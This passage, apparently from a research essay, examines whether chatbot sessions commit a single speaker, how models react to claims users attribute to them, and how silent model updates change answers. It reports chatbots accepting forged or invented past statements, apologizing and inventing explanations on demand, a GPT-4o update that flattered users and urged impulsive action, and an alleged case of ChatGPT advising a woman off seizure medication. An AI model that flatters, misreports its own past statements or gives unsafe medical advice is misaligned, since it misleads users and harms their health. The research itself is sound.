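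Measured consistency on moral questions depends heavily on the model and the test. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical questions days or weeks later. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) used a much stricter test. It ran moral dilemmas 100 times each on four older models, which made the same choice every time in only 52.4% of cases. A model that departs from its usual choice 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing this test.

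People can also give slightly different answers to a moral question without contradicting themselves. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rated things like a patient's responsibility on five- or seven-point scales, and the typical model chose its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Calling a patient responsible one day and not responsible the next would be a contradiction, but someone who picks four and then five may just find the case difficult.

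### One speaker or two doctors

If a single speaker gave both answers about the medicines, it contradicted itself and owes the user a correction. If each session is a separate speaker, the user has had two opinions, as a patient might from two doctors, and neither session has to account for what the other said.

Graham and colleagues' definition doesn't determine which description is right. Two doctors can give answers that no single agent could consistently endorse, and we don't call the pair incoherent. When we call a model incoherent, we assume it ought to have one position, which is reasonable to want from a product whether or not it is a speaker.

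Two sessions are less independent than two doctors because they share the same weights. A second opinion is useful partly because the second doctor may have trained elsewhere and may make different mistakes. In the gum disease study, Claude was wrong in seven of the 12 cases where its three sessions split two to one, and in seven of the 92 where they all agreed. A split was therefore a good warning, but asking again could not expose the errors that Claude made every time. Three sessions that all answer "safe" give a user much weaker evidence than three doctors could.

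But this doesn't make the sessions one speaker, just as doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook aren't one speaker.

### An object that nobody chose

Both descriptions assume that whoever answered on Monday had a view about the medicines and reported it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to show why this may be wrong. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot has answered that the object is not alive, is made by people and fits in a pocket. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was a key. The user then regenerates the last reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a coin, which also fits its earlier answers.

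Both objects fit all the earlier answers, but if the chatbot had chosen a key at the start, it should have named the key again. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never chose an object and instead produced each answer to fit the ones before. They describe the objects that still fit as "in superposition" until the chatbot names one.

Asking about the medicines in a new session is much like pressing that button. Perhaps nothing determined that Monday's answer would be "safe" until the service drew the word. The cases differ because the medicines either are or are not safe together, and a model may represent that fact internally even when its answer is wrong, whereas there is no fact about the secret object until somebody chooses one.

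*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) proves the point about secret objects. Suppose the chatbot has to choose a secret word, and the board shows "ca_", so the word could be "cat" or "cap". If the player guesses T, the right reply is yes for "cat" and no for "cap". But a chatbot that works only from the visible conversation has the same text in both cases. Its chance of answering yes is therefore the same in both, so it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly for both words.

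To test this, they let models play four turns and then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about particular words that fitted the board. A model passed if it kept the word secret during the four turns and, in the other copies, said yes only to the word it had revealed in the first. Ordinary chat models passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the same models could keep their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, they passed in 82% to 98%. The largest model passed every time if it kept a short private note and rewrote it each turn. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that a hidden monologue would solve the problem. The secret is missing because companies usually set up their chat services to discard the model's reasoning after each turn.

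The proof also depends on the chatbot's being able to choose different words, because memory matters when the answer could vary. A chatbot that always played "cat" would be consistent without any private memory. Similarly, a model that calls the medicines unsafe every time needs no record of Monday's session to give the same answer on Thursday.

Monday's answer may still have committed someone. If a friend asks whether you are coming to dinner, and you say yes without having thought about it before, you have still said that you are coming. Similarly, there may have been no opinion about the medicines before the word "safe" appeared, but the word was in the transcript from then on, and the user acted on it.

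### Committed to the odds

The assistant might instead be committed only to the spread of its answers, in this case 90% "unsafe" and 10% "safe". Monday's and Thursday's answers would then be two draws from the same spread, so there would be no inconsistency to correct.

But the user read a single answer rather than a spread of them. It said that the medicines were safe together, and the user repeated this to a sister. Suppose a weather forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, but decides what to announce by drawing one of ten cards, nine of which say "rain". If she draws the tenth card and announces that tomorrow will be dry, her listeners can hold her to that, and she can't defend herself by pointing to the other nine.

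The spread also depends on things unrelated to medicines, such as the temperature setting. Suppose the answer depends only on whether the assistant picks the word "safe" or "unsafe". To apply a temperature T, the service raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, it has about 0.99 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 2. An engineer who raised the temperature to make the assistant's poems livelier would also change its supposed position on drug safety.

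A chatbot could take on something like this commitment by telling the user how much its answers vary. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add words such as "possibly" and "likely" according to how often their repeated answers agreed, while leaving the answers largely unchanged. *SelfReflect* (2025) sets the harder task of describing, in one reply, all the answers a model might give and how likely each is. It finds that models can do this if they are first given a sample of their own answers to summarize.

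Hambrick and colleagues' results show why the warning matters. When they repeated their questions about doses, Claude's answers matched least often, and ChatGPT's matched only slightly more often. But Claude acknowledged its uncertainty in all 18 of the replies they checked for this, and ChatGPT in none. A doctor who got two different doses from Claude, unlike one who got them from ChatGPT, had at least been warned that each might be wrong.

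### Using another person's answer

Suppose one of the 900,000 people who read "unsafe" hears from a neighbour that the assistant called the same medicines safe. He opens a new session and asks it to justify that answer. On Brandom's account, he is entitled to pass the question back to whoever made the claim, even though it was made to someone else. If each conversation is a separate speaker, he has to ask in the neighbour's chat. If the speaker is the model's weights or the persona, he can ask in any session, but that speaker is also committed to the opposite answer, which it gave to him.

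He can't demand compensation because of the neighbour's answer, since he never relied on it. Moffatt, who had relied on Air Canada's chatbot, recovered money. The consumer association in the Hamm case had not relied on a chatbot and won only an order to stop the false claims. So people who were never misled may have good reason to demand that a speaker stop making a claim, but only those who relied on the claim can ask the speaker to compensate them.

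In the boots example, the chatbot's wording matters. If it tells one customer, "You can have 60 days," the shop may have made an exception for her that doesn't apply to other customers. If it tells her, "Our refund period is 60 days," it has described a rule for everyone. A customer who was told "30 days" can then reasonably show the shop her screenshot and ask which figure is right. But if he bought his boots expecting 30 days, he has a weaker case for insisting on 60 than she does.

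### Who could take the answer back

More measurements of consistency will not show whether two sessions are one speaker, because two doctors could agree about every patient for a year, and one doctor can give different answers on different days. It would be more useful to find out who can withdraw the claim about the medicines for everyone who received it. A pharmacist who has told some customers that a combination is safe and others that it isn't can end the contradiction by giving up one of the claims and telling the customers who heard it.

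A retraction in one session reaches only that session's user. If it took effect in every other session, there would be a much better case for treating the sessions as a single speaker. Retraining the model could stop a mistake from recurring, but it would not inform anyone who had already read it.

The company can correct the assistant, announce the mistake and, if it has kept the conversations, find the people who read that the medicines were safe. If it vouched for those answers, the company is the speaker and has contradicted itself. Even if it vouched only that the assistant was careful, Thursday's complaint should prompt it to look for the other users who got the same answer, since there may be 100,000 of them and some may still be taking the pills.

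## How models respond to claims they are said to have made

On Thursday, the user may begin a new session by saying, "On Monday you told me these two medicines were safe together." Nothing in the session confirms this. The user could be quoting Monday's answer exactly, misremembering it, or confusing it with something another chatbot said. The chatbot can reply in at least five ways:

- It can say that it has no memory of earlier conversations.
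- It can accept that it called the medicines safe together, and defend the claim.
- It can accept that it did so, and apologize.
- It can check afresh whether the medicines are safe together.
- It can question whether it ever said so.

A chatbot acknowledges a claim only when it accepts the claim as its own. If it replies "I have no memory of that," it leaves open whether it made the claim. Checking whether the claim is true doesn't amount to acknowledging it, since the chatbot could also check a claim in a magazine. A chatbot that questions whether it made the claim is declining to acknowledge it, which is the right response if it never made the claim.

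A careful chatbot could combine several of these replies in a conditional acknowledgement: "I can't see Monday's conversation, but if I told you that, I was wrong, and you shouldn't take them together." The airline's new press officer could honestly say about as much before checking the files.

Accepting a claim isn't enough, though. We also need to know whether the model's acceptance depends on its having made the claim. Suppose a man confesses to every crime the police ask him about. The police learn nothing from his confession to one burglary, even if he did commit it. Similarly, a chatbot that accepts whatever users say it said has not acknowledged Monday's answer in particular.

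### What chatbots have told users

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 754 conversations involving computer code from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In eight of the 754, the user seemed to assume that the service remembered earlier conversations, which it did not. The researchers had selected conversations that looked likely to contain misunderstandings, so this count is not an estimate of how common the assumption is.

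The chatbot did not always say that it couldn't remember earlier conversations. When one user asked it to repeat an earlier instruction, it explained that it retained nothing between interactions. When another asked it to redo "the previous programming problem you solved", it asked for details without mentioning that it couldn't remember the problem. When someone said that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, it asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

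Magnus and colleagues report a complaint much like the one in the medicines case. In October 2024, a user opened a session with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that it had given a wrong answer "the other day", which had cost the user $130. Copilot said it was sorry to hear that, asked what the topic was, and promised to provide the correct information "this time". It didn't ask whether the wrong answer had come from Copilot, and "this time" suggests that it had.

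In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 questions built around plausible but invented memories. Another model scored each reply from 0 (fully accepting the invention) to 100 (fully resisting it). Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 both averaged about 26, while GPT-4o mini averaged 68. Connecting the models to a store of real memories lowered their scores. The researchers instructed the models to act as the user's friend, which probably encouraged them to accept the invented memories. A shop's chatbot with stricter instructions might do better.

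### When the transcript contradicts the user

A false attribution should be easier to spot if the model's real answer is still in the conversation. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", in which psychologists secretly swap what a person chose for something else, then ask why they chose it. Fifteen models picked the better reply in each pair of chatbot replies and explained why. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger.

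Nine models accepted a false claim about which reply they had preferred in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in between 4.1% and 33%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 criticized a reply as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had preferred this reply, it praised the reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Most of the models detected false reports of a choice they had just explained. But when Wu had them state choices without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted false attributions significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its actual choice was still in the text. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the claim with the wording of their earlier explanations rather than keeping track of what they had chosen.

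People did even worse on a similar task, although they couldn't look back at their choices. Wu secretly swapped four choices made by each of 50 people, who failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant praised a substituted reply as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Such mistakes don't prove that a person or a model is incapable of acknowledging what it said, but they do make a model's acceptance of a claim poor evidence that it made the claim.

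### Calling an answer the model's own

If a user tells a chatbot on Thursday that it made a claim on Monday, the chatbot has only the user's word for it. Just being told this can affect what a model says next.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. In another experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. So Gemma gave the visible answer extra weight because it was labelled as Gemma's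 own, not just because it was in the text.

Gemma did not always stick to an answer it was said to have given. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It was evidently rechecking the question as well as looking at what it had supposedly said.

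The experiment in *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Thursday's complaint because it refers to an earlier session. The researchers first told a model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the same model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument. In one version they didn't say where the argument came from, and in another they included a note that the model had produced it "in a separate earlier session".

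All seven models they tested gave up correct answers more often when they saw the note, though some were barely affected:

| Model | Gave up a correct answer, no note | Gave up a correct answer, with note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of all seven | 48.7% | 55.7% |

The note was true but misleading, because the model had written the argument only after the researchers told it to defend a wrong answer. It was no more committed to the argument than an actor is to her lines. A person who remembered the earlier session could have pointed this out, but the models more often treated the note as a reason to change their answer.

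The models also seem to have favoured their own arguments only when the arguments were labelled as theirs. Without a label, the longest arguments changed a model's answer 50.2% of the time if the same model had written them and 48.6% of the time if another model had.

If the user with the medicines begins by telling Thursday's session that it called the combination safe on Monday, the model may become more likely to repeat the mistake, especially if the user also pastes in Monday's reasons. An angry complaint could have the opposite effect, because models often agree with users who object. The user would do better to ask the question again before mentioning Monday's answer.

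### Words put in a model's mouth

Researchers can also write part of a chatbot's reply and present it to the model as its own, a technique called prefilling. They can use it to test whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said the word was an accident.

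To find out how the models could tell that a word had been inserted, Lindsey added a pattern representing that word to their activations while they were reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional more often and made up explanations of why it had come to mind. The effect did not appear when he added the pattern after the word. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with what it had been about to say, not only with the visible text.

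That is much closer to recognizing one's own words than matching a transcript is. It also shows how an intervention can make a model accept words it didn't choose. But the method depends on internal states from earlier in the same conversation. A new session doesn't have them, so Thursday's chatbot can only judge whether the quoted answer sounds like something it would say.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that trained chatbots recognize their own text. In the paper, Llama 3.1 70B is told that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply. It must look for clues, such as an abrupt change of style, and decide who wrote it.

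Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that a model's answer about whether it wrote a reply can be inconsistent with its behavior. They used harmless preferences, such as whether it prefers independent games or blockbusters, on which a model had given the same answer to seven versions of the question. In one test, they inserted an earlier reply expressing the opposite preference and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, still said it had written the inserted reply.

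A chatbot that rejects a claim is not necessarily denying that it made the claim. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified text as someone else's, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

Across three ways of inserting text, Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions that conflicted with its preferences, and it never disowned text it had written. With more detailed prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in one of these tests. But models also relied on poor clues. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded, which makes their claims less useful to people who rely on that work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

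When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations containing replaced replies, the models also almost never objected unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Newer models may be more likely to notice when a user misquotes them, but these models probably won't.

### Apologies on request

In *Are conversational large language models speakers?* (2024), Piwek describes asking two chatbots in July 2024 to multiply large numbers and then challenging their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, offered to "recompute once again" after each challenge. Piwek thought both responses were appropriate for a machine, but quite unlike those of a speaker who cares how others judge what they say.

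Both models are now long out of date, but the two habits are worth distinguishing. Conceding depends on whether the user objects, while recomputing, if the chatbot really does it, depends on the arithmetic. Who gave the original answer doesn't matter in either case.

In a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied 24 WildChat conversations in which users pursued a chatbot's mistake over several messages. Some users contradicted the chatbot, and some tested it with questions whose answers they already knew. Others suggested an explanation, such as that it had deceived them, and asked it to confirm this. Some just complained.

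The title comes from a user who kept getting wrong links to a laptop maker's website from ChatGPT. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologized and said the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". If the user treats the chatbot as something that can explain itself, it produces an explanation, even though it has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer.

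*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) contrasts chatbots, which apologize freely when they have made something up, with pathological liars, who typically deny the lie or escalate it. We learn something from a human apology partly because people often find it hard to apologize, so we learn much less from an apology that appears whenever someone complains.

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology cannot repair a relationship the way a human's can. A human apology can do so because the speaker recognizes that someone was wronged and accepts responsibility. In their view, this requires a speaker who can think of the wrong as something *I* did. A chatbot says "I" because the word was common in its training text, and they deny that this gives the chatbot beliefs about itself.

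People who think chatbots have something like beliefs may reject that argument, but Magnus and colleagues make another point that doesn't depend on it. Chatbots tend to apologize because a user is unhappy, whether or not the user has good grounds. We wouldn't take a person's apologies as sincere if they did this, since they might just want to smooth things over. Magnus and colleagues accept that a chatbot could convey something useful if it apologized more for serious mistakes and declined to apologize when it had made none. It still wouldn't be remorseful, but its apologies would at least help users find out what had gone wrong.

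### Checking the facts or checking the record

The user with the medicines most needs to know whether to stop taking them. A chatbot that checks the combination again and gives the right answer, without addressing who said what, is more useful than one that recognizes Monday's claim and repeats it even if it was wrong.

The customer with the boots tells a new session, "Last month you said I had 60 days." The chatbot checks the shop's policy and replies that the period is 30 days. That may be correct, but it doesn't address her complaint that she was told 60.

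The chatbot also shouldn't just take the customer's word for it. If it replies, "Yes, I did, and you have 60 days," it has made a new statement on the shop's behalf, and the shop may now be committed to 60 days even if she invented the earlier promise. A shop whose chatbot accepts every such claim is in effect letting customers set its refund terms. The chatbot should look up the old conversation or pass her to an employee who can.

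### Telling acknowledgement from compliance

An experiment with genuine and forged transcripts could show which of these things a chatbot is doing. Researchers would first ask a model several hundred factual questions in separate sessions and log the answers. They would choose questions the model sometimes gets wrong, so that the log contained both true and false claims. They would then have the same model forge answers by reversing the claims in some of the genuine ones, so that the two kinds could not be told apart by style.

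In a new session, a user would quote one of these answers, say the chatbot gave it last week, and ask about it. Half the quotations would be genuine and half forged, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half.

No model could reliably tell from the quotation alone whether it was genuine, because the same sentence might be genuine in one trial and forged in another. The researchers would therefore let the model search the log in some trials and withhold it in others. Without the log, the model should say that it can't tell.

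With the log available, three kinds of chatbot would respond differently:

| Quotation | Complies with the user | Only checks the facts | Acknowledges its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and true | Accepts it | Confirms the fact | Accepts it and stands by it |
| Genuine and false | Accepts it | Corrects the fact | Accepts it and withdraws it |
| Forged and true | Accepts it | Confirms the fact | Denies saying it but agrees |
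| Forged and false | Accepts it | Corrects the fact | Denies saying it and corrects it |

Forged quotations that happen to be true are especially useful, because a chatbot has no reason to disown them except that it didn't say them. A simple score would be

A = P(accepts | genuine) − P(accepts | forged)

where each term is the share of those quotations that the chatbot accepts as its own. If it accepts 95% of the genuine ones and 93% of the forged ones, it scores only 0.02, however graciously it apologizes. If it accepts 90% and 10%, it scores 0.8.

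The researchers should also make some users calm and others angry. If the chatbot accepts more forgeries from angry users, it is responding to their anger and not to the log. Models seldom question inserted text unprompted, so some users should complain without asking whether the chatbot really gave the answer, to see whether it searches the log anyway.

An employee with the same log could get a perfect score without having made any of the claims, so the test wouldn't show whether the thread, the weights, the persona or the company was committed to them. But a shop's chatbot that passed could find the 60 days in the customer's old conversation and tell her the shop had said so, and it wouldn't tell that to someone who had made the figure up.

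## Whether a commitment survives a silent model update

Even a chatbot that finds Monday's answer in a log may no longer run on the model that wrote it. Suppose that on Tuesday night the company replaces the assistant's weights without announcing it, and keeps the same name and chat window. The old model nearly always called the two medicines safe together, and the new one nearly always calls them unsafe. Some views of who is committed imply that Thursday's user is talking to a new speaker, while others imply that the same speaker has changed its answer without telling anyone.

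### What can change behind one name

The company can also change an assistant's answers without touching the weights. It can edit the hidden instructions, add a filter that blocks some replies, send messages to a different model, or alter how long a model reasons before it answers. Users and developers are not equally exposed to these changes:

| Change | What users usually learn | What developers can do |
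|---|---|---|
| New weights | Major launches, but not always smaller updates | Ask for a dated version while the company offers one |
| New hidden instructions | Usually nothing at the time | Write their own |
| New safety filters | Perhaps only that some replies look different | Little, if the filter runs outside the model |
| Routing among models | Depends on the product | Choose a single model |
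| More or less reasoning | Depends on the product | Fix the setting, where there is one |

A developer can use a dated version of a model, which the company promises not to change, or a general name, which the company can point at a newer model at any time. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used both in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas. The GPT-5 model they tested had a name ending in "latest", while the one that helped grade it had a name with a date in August 2025.

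Fixing a chatbot to a dated version of its model works only until the company retires that version. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, reports that the available versions of Google's Gemini changed twice while the researchers were designing their test. In categories such as physical violence, the last version they tried attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. A boot shop that had tested its chatbot on one version might likewise have to move to another.

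### How much answers have changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the changes. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4% went from wrong to right.

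Some answers would have changed even without an update. To measure this, Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, but answers differed between the two versions on 27%. GPT-4's response rate on the survey fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. In March it predicted that the United States would become less important in the world. Asked again in June, it replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, without defending or retracting its earlier answer.

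Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. They used 14 scripted openings, with another model playing the troubled user for 20 turns. When the benchmark's creator ran these tests in mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) as helpful behaviour (such as suggesting outside help). By early October, it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, so a difference in the testing probably doesn't explain the reversal.

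Ordinary users are badly placed to notice silent model updates. *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a round-up of complaints on the blog The AI Downside, describes people who felt that their chatbots had got worse but could not prove it. Their complaints are better evidence that users suspected a change than that any particular update took place.

### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that the company reversed. OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the hidden instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

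In less than a week, ChatGPT's users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. Someone who asked about two medicines on Monday 28 April and again on Thursday 1 May could easily have had an answer from the new model on Monday and from the old one on Thursday.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. It also suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had made the model more eager to please. Rating responses is the closest most users can come to penalizing a chatbot, and in this case the ratings seem to have made it less trustworthy.

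That August, OpenAI began letting the model change from one message to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower one that reasons longer, and a router that picks between them based on factors such as the conversation's complexity. Smaller models took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, so the same question could go to a different model a month later even if neither model had changed.

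Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. After complaints, OpenAI let users choose between modes, and according to The Decoder, they could see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. OpenAI then began testing a second router, which sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn this routing off, and The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only if they asked. A question about two medicines might therefore have gone to a different model if the user sounded frightened rather than calm.

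### A new speaker or a change of mind

If no one is committed to what a chatbot says, an update that corrects its answers is like replacing a faulty instrument with a better one, and there is no commitment to withdraw.

If the commitment belongs to the weights, the weights that made Monday's claim have been replaced by Thursday. They may still exist, because a developer that pinned the old version can keep using it, and that developer's chatbot will keep calling the medicines safe. When OpenAI reversed its update in April 2025, the old weights would have resumed their old commitments, while the weights that had made the claims of those few days were withdrawn.

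Someone who holds this view also has to decide how much retraining produces a new speaker. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so if every update counts, no speaker lasts long. Loi mentions lineage as one of the ways other researchers have drawn the boundary of an AI's identity. If the speaker is the whole succession of models, Thursday's answer would be a change of mind by the same speaker.

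If the persona keeps its name and manner after the update, the assistant has reversed itself without admitting it. It can't admit it, because a new session has no record of the earlier answer. If it tells the user, "I would never have called those safe together," this may be true of the new model, but the assistant did call them safe before the update.

On the thread view, the update matters only if the user reopens Monday's chat, where the chatbot had answered "safe" and the new model is inclined to answer "unsafe". For Chalmers, the thread has then changed its mind, while for Beckmann and Butlin, a new speaker is correcting the previous one. Routing between models can raise the same question within a minute. Congdon suggests that if different GPT-5 models handle successive messages, the conversation contains two threads, although the definition he quotes from Chalmers allows one thread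 to pass between models.

The same company ran the chatbot on Monday, and it installed the new weights itself. If it vouched for Monday's answer, it has changed its position without saying so. It can't easily excuse itself by saying that a different model produced the answer, because it kept the chatbot's name and, with it, the trust that earlier answers had earned. If an airline secretly replaced its press officer and had the new one sign statements with the old one's name, it would get little sympathy for disowning an earlier statement because someone else had written it.

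In the boots example, the chatbot might start giving the refund period as 30 days instead of 60 for two reasons. The firm that trained the model may have corrected a mistake by releasing an updated model that no longer makes up the 60-day figure, or the shop may have shortened its refund period and edited the chatbot's instructions to match. Neither change affects a customer who has already bought her boots.

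### Ferrario's test

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a general rule for when an AI system survives a change. Andrea Ferrario, a researcher at the University of Zürich, thinks that AI systems need retraining to keep working properly, so new weights alone do not end one. He looks instead at what the system is for and at its "trustworthiness profile", a set of commitments defined in advance, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. He also assigns the system a level, written τ, for how well it meets them. A system at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if and only if

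- it has the same function at both times,
- it has the same trustworthiness profile at both times, and
- τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%. A change within a band does not affect the level.

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 94% of questions about combining medicines before Tuesday's update and 95% afterwards. Its level is 1 both times, so under Ferrario's rule the same system has reversed its answer. But if its accuracy rises from 88% to 93%, its level rises from 0.5 to 1, and the rule implies that a new system has replaced it. A company could then replace the system that misinformed the user simply by making it accurate enough to reach a higher level.

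Chen and colleagues' figures give equally odd results under the bands in Ferrario's example. GPT-4 survived from March to June 2023 if its function was to answer medical exam questions, although it changed about one answer in eight. It did not survive if its function was to recognize prime numbers, because its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Ferrario can reply that we have to settle the function first, which is easy for a machine that sorts parcels but much harder for a general assistant. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks what ChatGPT is for and suggests answering questions, automating work, providing comfort on a bad day, or possibly all three.

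Ferrario compares a system that loses its level and regains it to a watch that somebody takes apart and reassembles, which he counts as a different watch. If the flattery lowered GPT-4o's level, then by his account the version OpenAI restored was a third system, even though it had the same weights as the first.

The commitments in a trustworthiness profile also don't address Thursday's complaint, because they are standing commitments about how the system should perform. An assistant can keep a promise to be right nine times in ten and still always be wrong about these two medicines. Ferrario's test could help a hospital decide whether last year's safety checks still apply to its software, but the user can't use it to work out who should take back Monday's answer.

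### What a withdrawal would take

People who have already read Monday's answer would not know that the model had since been retrained. To withdraw that answer, the company would have to announce that its assistant's advice on medicines has changed, say which answers it has reversed, and contact people who may have relied on them.

OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates covers part of the first step. In a May 2025 post, the programmer Simon Willison compared the company's account of the GPT-4o episode to a good report on a service outage, though he had found its first notice rather thin (Willison, 2025). But an outage ends when service returns, while someone who got bad advice on Saturday may still be following it on Tuesday. OpenAI did not list any answers that users should disregard, though flattery is hard to reduce to a list of false statements.

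Such a list is possible for the medicines, but nobody can get it by inspecting the model's weights. The company would have to ask both versions its users' old questions and compare the answers, much as Chen and colleagues did. It should also ask the old version each question twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because any difference between two samples from one model must be noise. Suppose the new model contradicts the old one on 3% of a million questions, and the old one contradicts itself on 2%. The company would have 30,000 reversals to check, of which perhaps two thirds would have happened without the update.

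When an update reverses a chatbot's answer, the new answer may be the wrong one. GPT-4's June version replaced some correct medical answers with wrong ones, so a company that told everyone to trust the newest answer could do harm. Pharmacists would have to check the list of reversed answers to determine which were right.

When a manufacturer recalls a medicine, it can publish batch numbers so that people can check their boxes. A chatbot's answer seldom comes with a similar identifier, and the model's name is not enough if several versions share it. A newspaper can attach a correction to the original article explaining what it got wrong, though not every reader will see it. A chat company could similarly add a note to the saved conversation. It could also message the user, which would be worth the trouble for advice about medicines.

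Cara (2026), in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, reports a lawsuit in which the woman's parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication rapidly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. An update that corrected such advice for new users would not help someone already following it.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to have a system assessed again after a "substantial modification", but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk, as it does some medical devices. Ferrario explains that a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act then treats the modified system as new. Ferrario also mentions that authorities may have to consider notifying users or withdrawing a system after a serious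 incident.

These rules would not usually cover a general assistant or a shop's chatbot. Even where they apply, the rule on modifications requires a new assessment, but it doesn't require the provider to list the answers that were reversed or find the people who believed them. Calling the system new doesn't free the provider from responsibility for what the old one said, since the same company supplied both. In the Hamm case, Aesthetify quietly repaired its chatbot, but this did not satisfy the court even about future claims.

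### What would settle the point

If the company keeps the old version available, researchers can find out whether the update changed the answer by asking both versions about the medicines many times and comparing the difference between their answers with a null test. Kaplan points out that asking the assistant whether it has changed would not help, because the weights that may have changed also produce its description of itself.

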